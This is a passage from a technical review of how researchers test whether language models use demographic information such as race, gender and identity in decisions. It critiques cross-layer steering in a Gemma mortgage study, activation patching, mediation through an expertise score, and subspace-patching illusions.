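| Layer 24's own | 40 | 4,000 | 40% | 22° |
| Layer 46's | 5 | 6,000 | 60% | 31° |
| Layer 46's | 10 | 12,000 | 120% | 50° |
| Layer 46's | 40 | 48,000 | 480% | 78° |

At α = 10, the late vector adds twelve times as much as layer 24's own vector, and the effectiveness ratio is based on this comparison. The late vector at α = 10 also adds three times as much as layer 24's own vector does at α = 40. Every late dose in the experiment is larger than the largest dose of the layer's own vector, because matching that dose would take a multiplier of about 3.3, and Tripathy and Buckmann tried none that small.

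If the decision margin changes in proportion to the vector's length, the late vector could be only a third as effective per unit of length and still flip every approval at α = 10. The effectiveness ratio can therefore exceed 1 even if the late vector is weaker per unit of length than layer 24's own vector.

This conclusion depends on the invented length. The late dose at α = 10 equals the middle dose at α = 40 if μ(46) is four times as long as μ(24). If the ratio is larger, the late dose was the larger of the two, which could explain its stronger effect. If the ratio is smaller, the late vector flipped every approval at a lower dose than the one at which the middle layer's own vector flipped almost all of them, which would be evidence that the late vector's direction is more potent.

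Because μ makes up about 1 per cent of the state at both layers, the ratio should be close to the growth of the state. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured average state lengths in another Gemma model, which has 46 layers, of about 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the end. From the middle of that model to its end, the state therefore grows by a factor of between 2 and 13, a range that includes four. But Tripathy and Buckmann describe layer 24 of the mortgage model as the point where the divergence begins to grow from almost nothing, which suggests a ratio well above four.

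Late additions may be so long because the residual stream itself grows with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports that the stream in GPT-2 XL lengthens by about 4.5 per cent per layer through most of the network. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so writing larger new features reduces the influence of an old one, and this is easier than cancelling the old feature precisely. If this explains the growth, a late addition has to be longer than an earlier one to make up the same share of the state. Moving it back to layer 24 without rescaling increases that share. In the example, μ(46) goes from 1 per cent of the state to 12 per cent, before any multiplication by α.

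A vector of this size also weakens the signal from the rest of the application. Adding a vector 1.2 times as long as the state, at right angles to it, makes the state about 1.56 times as long. When the next layer normalises the result, the existing content, including the credit score and income, shrinks to 64 per cent of its usual size. At α = 40 it shrinks to 20 per cent, whereas layer 24's own vector at the same α leaves it at 93 per cent. Later attention blocks can recover some of the lost information from earlier tokens, but the model may still be deciding with a much weaker signal about the applicant's finances.

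*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by defining steering strength as a fraction of the state's length, between 0 and 1, because a fixed α can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. In the example above, the late vector at α = 10 would fall outside that range. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large multipliers reduced accuracy in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, where states are shorter. The same risk exists in Gemma 3, where, according to McDougall and colleagues, state lengths vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

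### A new direction or more of the same one

The late vector may also work simply because it contains a large amount of the middle one. If φ is the angle between μ(46) and μ(24), cross-layer steering adds this much along the direction of μ(24):

α ‖μ(46)‖ cos φ

At α = 10, the late vector adds 12,000 × cos φ along layer 24's direction, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. Layer 24's own vector adds 4,000 at α = 40 and flips almost every approval. The late vector adds the same amount if cos φ is one third. If cos φ is higher, it adds more along that direction than ordinary steering did at any strength, and this is enough to explain its success.

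Suppose instead that the later additions are at right angles to μ(24). The cosine is then 100/1,200, or about 0.08, and the late vector adds only 1,000 along μ(24), the same as ordinary steering at α = 10. Any extra flips would have to come from what the later layers added in a new direction, or from the general effect of a large disturbance.

Existing measurements do not give this cosine. Gahtan and colleagues found that passages with similar contributions from one layer tend to have similar contributions from another. But their similarity measure ignores rotation, so two layers can score highly even if they represent the same thing along entirely different directions.

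A low cosine would not show that the late vector has a different function either. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained separate steering vectors at different layers to improve a model's reasoning, and the vectors performed about equally well. But the shift an early vector produced at a later layer was nearly at right angles to that layer's own vector. Further tests suggested that steering at different layers relied on different mechanisms. In Gemma, too, the middle and late vectors might both cause denials, but in different ways.

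### How strong the evidence against noise is

The flips are evidence that the late difference is not pure noise. A random vector of length 12,000 would typically add only about 190 along μ(24), less than the 500 that layer 24's own vector adds at α = 5. In a linear model, a random vector is also as likely to raise a margin as to lower it, but layer 46's vector pushed all 32 margins below zero.

This reasoning fails if any sufficiently large disturbance makes Gemma deny a loan. Ordinary steering carries the same risk, but it is more serious at these doses because the model may default to denial when the signal from the applicant's details is weak. Tripathy and Buckmann did not repeat the cross-layer test with random vectors or with vectors from pairs of same-race names. The results from their four late vectors also aren't independent confirmations. The layer 46 vector is the layer 44 vector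 plus what two more layers added, so the two probably have much in common.

"Noise" could also mean a systematic by-product of processing two lists of names, with no connection to creditworthiness. Late vectors from the stricter placebo lists, which differ in something other than race, could test for this, but random vectors can't.

### Why the same vector can do nothing at layer 46

Even if further controls confirm that the late vector carries a real signal, that would not show that the model has learned to suppress it. The read-out direction changes with depth, because layers 25 to 48 still process whatever enters at layer 24, while only two layers remain after layer 46. For example, a state might consist of two numbers, with the margin depending on the first at layer 24 and on the second at layer 46. Adding a vector that lowers only the first number would then cause denials at layer 24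 but have no effect at layer 46, even though no layer specifically ignores race.

Output parity implies that the late difference does not affect the final read-out, but it might still affect a decision if an earlier layer received it. When the model answers with a single letter, information at the last token normally moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 25 never receives layer 46's output. Cross-layer steering creates a route from the later layer back to the earlier one.

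The model may also have computed its decision before the late layers. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied 41 language models acting as judges. Patching could change a verdict at a depth that was typically 58 per cent of the way through the network, while a decoding tool called a lens could first read the verdict at 91 per cent. In a model with 48 layers, these depths are about layers 28 and 44. The patching point came before the lens point in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. If Gemma is similar, steering at layer 24 acts just before the decision forms, while the late racial differences arise mostly afterwards and have little effect on it.

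In the same judges, though, steering became more effective with depth, with a measured slope of 0.13 at 20 per cent of depth, 0.47 at 50 per cent and 1.70 at 90 per cent. Early computation alone therefore does not explain why this particular vector fails in Gemma's late layers.

Steering in late layers has sometimes failed for reasons that probably do not apply here. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) suggests that when a vector changes writing style in a late layer, too few layers remain to turn that change into visible wording. A choice between two letters should need much less processing. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that steering image tokens in a vision-language model had less effect in deeper layers because the model had stopped using those tokens, and setting them to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of its text.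 Gemma can't stop using the last token, because it computes the answer from that token's final state.

Training may still cause the suppression. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how language models read out what they represent, which is the kind of change Tripathy and Buckmann have in mind. But a cross-layer test on one instruction-tuned model cannot show whether the suppression came from instruction tuning or was already present in the base model. Tripathy and Buckmann list the unclear causal role of instruction tuning among their limitations.

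### Other experiments that move states between layers

The cross-layer experiment appears to have no published replies or replications. But researchers have moved internal states between layers for other purposes, and their results help us judge how surprising this experiment's result is.

*Patchscopes* (2024) provides a general framework for such transfers, in which researchers insert a state from one run of a model into another run at a chosen layer and test what the remaining layers can extract from it. Here, layers 25 to 48 act as a decoder for the late vector. Success shows that these layers can turn the vector into a denial, but it does not show what layers 47 and 48 do with the same vector in its usual place.

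In back-patching, researchers copy a state from a late layer into an earlier layer of a second run on the same prompt, so that the layers in between process it again. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) tried this with Gemma-2 on words that have several meanings. Many pairs of layers gave modest improvements, but copying late states into the earliest layers regularly made performance worse. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) repeated the copying up to ten times in vision-language models, and accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of task and model. The paper attributes the decline to the states becoming less and less like those the model was trained to process.

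The distance between the source and target layers can also matter. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) copied a state from a successful run of an audio model into a failed one. When the target layer was eight layers before the source, accuracy improved by at most 7 percentage points. The mortgage study moved its vectors back by 16 to 22 layers and found them more effective than the local vector. These results don't conflict, because replacing a whole state differs from adding a vector to it, but the contrast is another reason to check whether the late vectors' magnitude contributed to their effect.

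*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) shows most clearly why a control is needed. It used back-patching on two-step questions and compared the results with a control that copied in a state from a different prompt with a different answer. In the first run, moving states from layer 16 to layer 13 scored 36.7 per cent, but the control scored 29.0 per cent. In the second run, moving them from layer 19 to layer 10 scored 40.0 per cent against the control's 31.2, but this advantage vanished in the third run. Without the control, most of the score would have looked like an effect of the transferred information. The mortgage result is much larger than these differences, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but a wrong-source control could still reproduce much of it.

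Steering vectors from one model can also steer another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) took vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and used them to steer the 8-billion version. It first converted each vector with a fitted linear transformation, because the models' representations have different numbers of dimensions.

A similar conversion between layers of Gemma would correct for both scale and rotation, but steering with the converted vector could simply repeat the original test. A linear map that accurately turned each application's state at layer 46 into its state at layer 24 would also turn μ(46) into μ(24). Adding the raw direction at equal length is more informative because it tests whether the middle layers respond to the late vector without conversion.

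### A sharper version of the test

An improved experiment would begin by giving every vector v the same length, as a share c of the state's length at the target layer:

h̃ = h + c ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses this correction because a raw vector's strength varies unpredictably with its length and with the model. In Gemma, c = 0.01 would reproduce the natural size of the racial difference, and c = 0.4 would match layer 24's vector at α = 40. Measuring the change in margin at several values of c would avoid the ceiling on flip rates. If μ(46) lowers margins at layer 24 more than μ(24) does at equal length, its direction has the stronger effect at that layer. If it lowers them less, the original effectiveness ratio reflected vector length.

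The later additions then need a test of their own. Subtracting μ(24) from μ(46) isolates them literally, but if μ(24) is only a twelfth as long, the subtraction barely changes the vector. The additions may also contain a large component along μ(24). Removing that whole component gives a better test of whether the later layers wrote anything new:

d⊥ = μ(46) − (μ(46)·û)û, where û = μ(24)/‖μ(24)‖

If d⊥ lowers the margin more than control vectors of the same length, the late layers contain decision-relevant information in a direction the middle vector lacks. The controls should include random vectors and the later additions from same-race pairs. Additions from pairs that differ only in county would show whether other facts about an applicant produce the same effect.

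The reverse transfer, adding μ(24) at layer 46 and again at equal length, would test the late layers. If it changes decisions where μ(46) doesn't, the late layers still respond to the middle direction, and μ(46) fails because of its direction. The difference between high and low credit scores provides a comparison. Its layer-46 version should change decisions at that layer, because credit scores affect the final margins and the difference must therefore have a component along the read-out direction by the end. Its layer-24 version is more informative. If neither that version nor μ(24) changes decisions at layer 46, the late layers have finished using that kind of input for every attribute, not just race.

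Finally, researchers can calculate how far a vector would move the margin if it travelled straight to the output and no later layer responded to it:

D(v) ≈ (w_A − w_B)·(g ⊙ v) / RMS(h(48))

As before, w_A and w_B are the rows that produce the two answer logits, g contains the final normalisation's weights, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The last state before that normalisation is h(48). Existing results suggest that D is small for μ(46), since adding 40 times this vector at layer 46 flips few approvals. Adding ten times the same vector at layer 24 should then have an even smaller direct effect, as long as the final state has a similar length. The denials must therefore come mainly from how later layers process the vector. Calculating D would confirm this without relying on flip rates, and would show whether the last two layers offset a direct push towards "B".

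The possible explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Account | Late vector at layer 24, equal length | New part of the late vector (d⊥) at layer 24 | Layer 24's race vector at layer 46 | Layer 24's credit vector at layer 46 | Direct effect of μ(46) on the answer logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later additions are noise | Weaker than layer 24's own vector | Same as random and placebo vectors | No distinctive prediction | No distinctive prediction | Near zero |
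| More of the middle-layer direction | About as strong as layer 24's own vector | Same as random and placebo vectors | Little effect, like μ(46) | No distinctive prediction | Near zero |
| Decision computed before the late layers | Can match layer 24's own vector | Can exceed the controls | Little effect | Little effect | Near zero |
| Late difference off the final read-out | Can match layer 24's own vector | Can exceed the controls | Can change decisions if it points elsewhere | Can change decisions | Near zero |
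| Suppression by training | Can match layer 24's own vector | Can exceed the controls | Little effect after training, more in the base model | Changes decisions in both models | Near zero after training, towards denial in the base model |

The accounts can overlap. For example, training could suppress a racial signal by moving it off the final read-out, and only examining the base model would show that this had happened. The direct effect is near zero in almost every row because equal average margins already imply it, so it helps check the calculation more than it helps choose between accounts.

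The quickest of these checks need no further steering. Tripathy and Buckmann already have μ at every layer, so they can compute the ratio of the lengths of μ(46) and μ(24) and the cosine between them. A cosine above 4‖μ(24)‖/‖μ(46)‖ would mean that adding more of the middle-layer direction is enough to explain the complete flip.

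## Swapping and patching at natural strength

Tripathy and Buckmann never steered with less than five times the racial difference that a change of name produces. Patching works at the natural size, because it copies a state that the model computed for a real prompt. Suppose a researcher takes the last token's state for an applicant with a White-associated name and replaces it, at one layer, with the state for the matched applicant. The state then moves by exactly the difference for that pair, which has two parts:

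δᵢ = μ + εᵢ

The first part, μ, is the average over all pairs. The second, εᵢ, is what is specific to pair i, such as the effect of a particular name combined with a particular income. Steering enlarges μ and leaves out εᵢ, which may be the part that affects decisions. In the mortgage study, changing the name changed 22 decisions in no consistent direction. That pattern is hard to explain by μ but could come from εᵢ.

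Steering shows how a decision would change if applicants differed along the average direction far more than they actually do. Patching measures how much of a name's actual effect passes through the part of the network that the researcher replaced, so it comes closer to testing whether a model uses race on ordinary applications.

A complete state from a real prompt is also a state that the model can produce, which nobody has shown for a state steered at α = 40. Patching loses some of this advantage when it replaces only part of the state. The result then combines parts of the states from two applicants' prompts, and there may be no single prompt that would produce that combination.

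### The swap comes first

Before intervening inside the model, the researcher changes the name in the prompt and records how far the decision margin moves. That movement includes everything the model does with the name, through every path. Patches on single parts of the network come next, and each result is easiest to read as a share of the full swap:

share = (M_patched − M_original) / (M_swapped − M_original)

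In an invented example, an applicant has a margin of 0.70, and swapping the name lowers it to 0.50. Patching one attention head instead lowers it to 0.62, so 40 per cent of the name's effect passes through that head.

Robbani calls the effect of the full swap a ceiling, although a patch can exceed it. When two paths cancel, the full swap has no effect, but patching either path alone can have a large effect. A share well above 100 per cent can therefore indicate cancellation. It can also arise just because the ceiling is close to zero and dividing by it magnifies a small error.

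The second problem would arise in the mortgage study, where the average effect of a swap is close to zero. The remedy is to compare effects across pairs instead of dividing one average by another:

ΔM_patch,i = s · ΔM_swap,i + error

The slope s is the share of the name's effect that the patched part carries. Researchers can estimate it from 1,500 pairs even if the swap's positive and negative effects cancel out on average, as long as the swap changes the margins of individual pairs. They could reasonably start with the 22 pairs whose decisions differ, after checking that rounding did not cause the differences.

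Patching different tokens would also show at which layers the model uses the name. A patch on the last token's state has no effect before the first layer, where the two states are identical, and the full effect after the last layer. At each layer in between, the share of the full effect that the patch produces shows how much of the name's effect has reached the last token. Patching the name's tokens gives the reverse pattern, from the full effect at the start to none at the end, and is simplest when both names have the same number of tokens. If most of the effect reached the last token before layer 24, the growth of μ in the later layers would contribute little to the decision.

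A ceiling applies only to the cue that produced it. A name and a sentence in dialect changed the answers of Tonneau and colleagues' models in rather different ways, so a component's share of the effect may differ between the two cues.

### A map of groups inside Mistral

Robbani followed the same steps in the same order, but with survey answers instead of loans. Researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents by giving the model an identity and asking for that person's opinion. The simulated answers vary much less between groups than real ones do. Robbani wanted to know whether the model lacks information about the groups or fails to use it.

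The real answers came from 15 waves of the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey. Robbani divided respondents into 169 cells, each a combination of two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. The cells cover six pairs of attributes, including age and party, education and income, and race and ideology. The model was the base version of Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Its prediction for a cell is the set of probabilities it gives to the answer letters. Robbani scored predictions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one.

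For each pair of cells of the same type, Robbani first computed the distance between their real answers and the distance between their internal states at a given location in the network. The rank correlation between these two sets of distances is the location's fidelity. High fidelity means that groups with similar opinions also have similar internal states there.

Robbani tested 1,089 locations, so a good score could easily arise by chance. With shuffled labels, the best of the 1,024 heads could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type. Robbani therefore chose the best head on half of the cells and scored it on the other half. Fidelity was then 0.63 for age by party but only 0.21 for race by religion. Head H16 in layer 11 was significantly faithful for all six types. Part of this could reflect similarity between the group names, but the correlation stayed between 0.35 and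 0.59 for five types after Robbani controlled for that.

### What a full identity swap changes

Robbani then replaced the entire identity in the prompt. If p̂_A and p̂_B are the model's predictions for two groups, and p_B is the second group's real distribution of answers, the effect of the swap is

ceiling = W(p̂_A, p_B) − W(p̂_B, p_B)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. On average this came to about 0.004, while the model's predictions missed the real answers by about 0.37. The swap thus moved predictions by under 2 per cent of their error.

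That figure counts only movement towards the second group's real answers, so a prediction that moved far in an unhelpful direction would add nothing, or even subtract. A second estimate, which Robbani describes as the movement of the prediction itself, used other questions and gave 3.2 per cent. The instruction-tuned version of the model gave 3.9 per cent. The results behind both averages varied widely. In the base model, race by ideology reached 9.2 per cent and education by income 1.0 per cent.

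Comparing the shift with total error also makes the model's response look smaller than it is, because most of that error comes from the model being wrong about how Americans answer in general, not about how groups differ. For age by party, Robbani could predict a cell's answers to within 0.133 by averaging the real answers of the other cells, while the model's answers missed by 0.300. If 0.133 is roughly how far a group lies from the rest, a shift of 0.004 is about 3 per cent of that distance. On one question Robbani highlights, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 points, and swapping the identity moved the prediction by 1.7 points. The model underuses the identity by all of these measures, but the "under 2 per cent" figure makes its response look smallest.

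### Patching layer 11

With so small a ceiling, a weak intervention had little chance of showing anything. Robbani first patched one to three heads at the last token and found no effect. The main experiment was broader. It replaced the output of all 32 heads in a layer, at the tokens that state the respondent's identity, so that every later token could pick up the change. For a head's output x and the output d from the donor group's prompt, the patch is

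x̃ = x + α(d − x)

With α = 1, the patch is a plain replacement. Robbani repeated it at each of the 32 layers for all six types. Each type had 12 pairs of groups, and each pair was tested on the 20 questions where the two groups' real answers differed most.

The 240 results for each type are not independent, because each pair of identities contributes 20 of them. Robbani averaged the results within each pair, which left 12 numbers. If the patch does nothing, each number is as likely to be negative as positive, so the test reverses their signs in all 4,096 possible ways and counts how often the total effect is at least as strong as the observed one.

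| Type | Fidelity | Ceiling | p at layer 11 | p at the best layer, corrected for trying 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education by income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Race by ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.0020 | 0.066 |
| Age by party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 | 0.27 |
| Race by party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Race by religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Religion by party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

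Only the result for race by ideology remains significant after correction for multiple tests. Its p-value is 0.0020, meaning that about eight of the 4,096 sign patterns gave a result at least as strong. This is below the threshold of 0.0042 that Robbani set for twelve tests at two fixed layers. The patch moved predictions by 42 per cent of the ceiling. The result depends on Robbani having chosen layer 11 in advance, because of the faithful head there. If the layer had instead been picked as the best of 32, the p-value would be 0.066.

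Robbani concludes that the faithfulness of a model's internal map and the model's use of that map are separate properties, because the clearest causal effect appeared in a type with one of the poorest maps. *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) draws the same distinction between demographic representation and causal effect.

The general point is sound, but Robbani's six types are weaker evidence for it than they appear. In three of them, the full swap has almost no effect (a ceiling of 0.0032 or less), so a patch has little to recover. Of the three informative types, one shows a clear patching effect, one shows a suggestive effect, and education by income shows no detectable effect at any layer, even though it has a faithful map and the highest ceiling.

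The way Robbani measured fidelity also helps explain the result for education by income. The prompts contained only the identity. When an opinion question followed, the fidelity of the layer 11 head for this type fell from 0.67 to 0.10, so the model had little of the faithful map left to use when it answered. Robbani shows that fidelity measured with the question present doesn't predict causal effects either, but a correlation across six types could miss a fairly strong relationship.

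There is another reason to doubt that the model encodes knowledge about the groups without using it in its answers. Robbani trained a probe to predict each group's real answers from the 128 numbers that the faithful head produces, and its predictions were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey than the model's own answers were. But the average of the other groups' answers, which ignores the respondent's identity, was closer still. The probe had mostly learned how people in general answer each question. Its predictions ranked the groups on a single question at best barely better than chance, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers.

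A null result from this patch also needs careful interpretation, because the patch replaces only layer 11's attention output at the identity tokens and leaves much of the identity in place. Everything the first ten layers added there stays in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it. That makes 42 per cent of the ceiling a lot to pass through one layer's attention, and the failures in other types may mean that the identity travels by several routes. Robbani checked this for age by party by patching layers 11 and 18 together, which hardly changed the result (p went from 0.019 to 0.016). Nobody has run the same check for education by income, where it matters most.

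Robbani patched only Mistral-7B, and with 12 pairs per type could easily have missed a moderate effect. Robbani also took the answers from letter probabilities, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely.

### A patch that moved answers the wrong way

The most consistent effect in Robbani's study was that patching only the faithful head in layer 11 moved predictions for race by religion away from the donor group's real answers. Patching this head did worse than patching a randomly chosen one in all 12 pairs, the most extreme result the test allows (p = 1/4,096). The effect was tiny (−0.0005), but it reappeared in a separate run (p = 0.005).

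To check whether overwriting a head simply damages the model, Robbani shuffled the 128 numbers in the donor's output, which keeps their size but destroys their pattern. The shuffled patch moved predictions twice as far as the real one, but in no consistent direction, so the drift requires a coherent identity. Patches from other groups of the same type caused a weak drift in the same direction, and the data are not enough to tell whether the particular donor matters.

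It is less clear what the patch got wrong, because Robbani's measure compares predictions with the survey, not with the model's own answers for the donor group. Suppose 60 per cent of a group supports some policy, but the model predicts 40 per cent for that group and 55 per cent for another. A patch from the first group that lowers the second group's prediction from 55 to 45 closes two-thirds of the gap between the model's predictions, but moves 10 points further from the first group's survey result. For race by religion, the model's prediction for a group was closer to that group's real answers than to another group's in 52 per cent of cases, no better than chance, so a patch could transfer the model's prediction for such a group perfectly and still not move closer to the group's real answers.

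Accuracy matters to anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with a model. But to find out whether a model *uses* an identity, it is better to measure against the model's own prediction after the full swap, using W(p̂_A, p̂_B) − W(p̂_patched, p̂_B). Lending has no survey to compare with, so the mortgage study would have to use the model's own swapped margin anyway.

Strengthening the patch to α = 5, which pushes the heads' outputs well past the donor's, moved predictions away from the truth in all three types that Robbani tried.

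### A competence score between group and decision

Patching can also test a specific explanation of how a demographic group affects a decision. In hiring, for example, a name might lower the model's estimate of a candidate's competence, and the lower estimate might lead the model to reject the candidate. The estimate would then be a mediator, a quantity through which the cause has its effect.

Let Y(g, s) be the hiring margin when the name comes from group g and the competence score takes the value it would have for group s. For names associated with White and Black people, W and B, the effect of the name splits into two parts:

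indirect effect = Y(W, B) − Y(W, W)

direct effect = Y(B, B) − Y(W, B)

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

The indirect effect passes through the score. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines bias reduction as removing a demographic feature's indirect effect on tasks where the feature is irrelevant, while keeping its effect on tasks where it is relevant. The equations also show that equal hiring rates don't rule out mediation, since a direct effect of the opposite sign can cancel the indirect one.

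Fuentes and Mueller, in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such a score in three instruction-tuned models. They took the average state for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", and called the result the expertise vector, e. A person's expertise score is the component of the state along it:

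E = h · e/‖e‖

The score is sensible in most respects. Models gave higher scores to people who said they worked in the field they were asking about, and higher scores to adults than to children.

For the hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller gave each model 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender, and asked for a yes or no. They then added or subtracted the expertise vector at a middle layer, with a multiplier of 5 or 10. The last two columns below give the average score of the candidates the unsteered model rejected and of those it hired.

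| Model | Hired, vector subtracted | Hired, no steering | Hired, vector added | Score if rejected | Score if hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 34.84 | 35.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 67.09 | 67.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Steering clearly affects hiring, most evenly in Gemma-2-2B. Yet no model hired people of different races or genders at significantly different rates. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that demographic attributes influence a representation that can control decisions, and that tests of behaviour alone would miss this influence.

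That conclusion depends on two links, one from group to score and one from score to decision. Most of the evidence for the first link comes from another task, in which users asked professional questions and added a remark such as "I'm a woman". Even there, the evidence on race and gender is mixed. The text describes Gemma-2-2B giving higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, but the caption of the figure that plots these scores reports no significant differences for gender or race. The caption may refer only to the reading level of the answers, which the figure also shows. Differences by income are clearer and appear in both the scores and the answers.

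The paper's main text states that the internal signals differ between groups in the hiring task, but its appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores. In Gemma-2-2B, the average scores were 34.94 for Black women, 35.05 for Black men, 34.91 for White women and 35.07 for White men. Averaged over gender, the racial difference is about 0.005, compared with 0.23 between hired and rejected candidates. Men scored higher than women, by 0.11 among Black candidates and 0.16 among White candidates. All four groups had the same CVs, so comparing scores for the same CV could show whether this gender difference is reliable.

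The steering result can be turned into a prediction for a difference of this size. In Gemma-2-2B, a multiplier of 5 changed the hiring rate by about 25 points, or 5 points per unit. If the response is linear, a natural difference ΔE in the score should change the hiring rate by

5 × ΔE/‖e‖ points

Even if e had a length of only 1, a racial difference of 0.005 would predict a gap of 0.025 percentage points, or one hire in 4,000. A longer vector would make the gap smaller. The equal hiring rates are therefore expected, and explaining them doesn't require a hidden bias that is being suppressed.

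Even within the same task, a name can affect a score and the score can affect decisions without the name affecting decisions through the score. For example, a name might lower the score only for junior candidates, while the score affects decisions only about senior candidates. On average, the name lowers the score and a lower score reduces the chance of being hired, but no candidate loses a job because of the name. A different problem arose with Llama-3-8B. Adding the expertise vector made it hire more people, but without steering, the candidates it rejected tended to have slightly higher scores than those it hired. Adding the vector can therefore change this model's decisions even if the model doesn't ordinarily base them on it.

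A direct test would set the score to its natural value for the other group and change nothing else. With ê for the expertise vector scaled to length one, the patch is

h̃ = h_W + ((h_B − h_W) · ê) ê

The average change in the hiring margin estimates the indirect effect through that layer. If this average is zero but the full swap has an effect, the name affects the decision in some other way.

### When a patch finds too much

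The patch just described replaces one direction of the state and leaves the others alone. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that patching a subspace, meaning one or a few directions, can be misleading. The output can change as if the patch had changed the feature under study, when the patch has actually activated a pathway that is dormant on ordinary prompts. They call this an interpretability illusion.

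A state of two numbers is enough to produce one. Let the first number be 1 for White-associated names and −1 for Black-associated names, and suppose that no later layer reads it. Let the second be 0 for every applicant, although later layers would respond if it ever changed:

M = 0.7 + 2 × (second number)

In this network, the name cannot affect the decision. The two applicants differ by (−2, 0). Patching along the diagonal, the direction that weighs both numbers equally, transfers only the part of that difference that lies along it, which is (−1, −1).

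| Patch into the application with the White-associated name | State | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0.7 |
| Whole state | (−1, 0) | 0.7 |
| Diagonal only | (0, −1) | −1.3 |

The diagonal patch makes the model deny the loan by reading the racial difference from an unused number and writing part of it into a number that race never changes.

The expertise vector could have this defect. If e were the diagonal, changing the name would change the score and steering along e would change decisions, so both links would hold, and the mediation patch would appear to confirm the chain. Only the whole-state patch, or a plain swap of names, would show that the name has no effect on the decision. A partial patch that changes decisions more than the whole-state patch at the same place is therefore suspect, though real cancellation between two parts of the state can produce the same result.

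The group difference vector μ is less prone to this problem. It is the average of real differences, so patching along it at natural strength moves the average state exactly as a change of names does. In the toy network, μ is (−2, 0), and patching along it has no effect. Directions found by searching for the largest effect on the output carry more risk, because the search can pick out any pathway that affects the output, even a dormant one.

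*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends a method of this kind, distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that exchanging it between prompts produces the expected answers. The reply shows that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the definition would rule out some good explanations. It also attributes the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to the way they trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition is fair, because a feature spread over several units can be real even if the next layer ignores one of them. But a check is still needed, and Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching; they ask for further evidence that the model uses the patched subspace.

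Patching a whole state can also lead researchers to overestimate the effect of a demographic representation, because the patch carries over everything that differs between two prompts. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared 1,034 pairs of prompts that made the same request, one in wording associated with women and the other in wording associated with men. Replacing a layer's activations on the first prompt with those from the second changed the output most in layers 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Probes for the type of wording were most accurate at layer 5, and the paper takes the agreement between these results as a sign that the model uses what the probes detect.

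The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper measured the change by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and the five layers with the highest values differed by less than 3 per cent, from 6.396 to 6.574. If the patch covers every token, replacing a very early layer also comes close to replacing the prompt, so a large effect there is almost guaranteed. Nor does KL divergence separate changes caused by an impression of the user's gender from changes caused by different words. Dividing by the effect of the full swap would put the layers on a meaningful scale, and testing pairs of prompts that differ only in wording unrelated to gender would show how much of the effect is specific to gender.

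### When a patch finds too little

Patching can miss an effect when the information sits in several places. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, patching one token never transferred a task learned from examples. Disrupting any single example's token did no harm, since the others carried the same information. Disrupting the position of the final question damaged between 53 and 100 per cent of the answers, so a position can be necessary even when patching it alone cannot transfer the task.

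A mortgage prompt has fewer places to repeat a name, but the states of later tokens, such as the county or the loan amount, may still contain traces of it. Replacing only the states at the name's tokens at a middle layer would leave those traces in place, and the last token could still attend to them. Self-repair can also hide an effect if other components compensate for the patched one.

The remedy is to widen the patch step by step, from one head to a layer's attention output, then to the whole state at one token, and finally to all the tokens from the name onwards. The widest patch must reproduce the full swap, which also checks the code. If the effect appears only with the widest patches, the model spreads the information across many places. If the full swap has no effect on any applicant's margin, a narrower patch can reveal only paths whose effects cancel each other out.

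Some attributes may need a wider patch than others. Ahsan and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found that three open-weight models kept information about a patient's gender in a small part of their feed-forward layers. Patching it changed the patients the models invented for particular conditions, as well as predictions that correlate with gender, such as the risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out, and patching could change it only partly. A failed narrow patch is therefore weaker evidence against a causal role for race than for gender.

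## Erasing the group direction to test whether decisions depend on it

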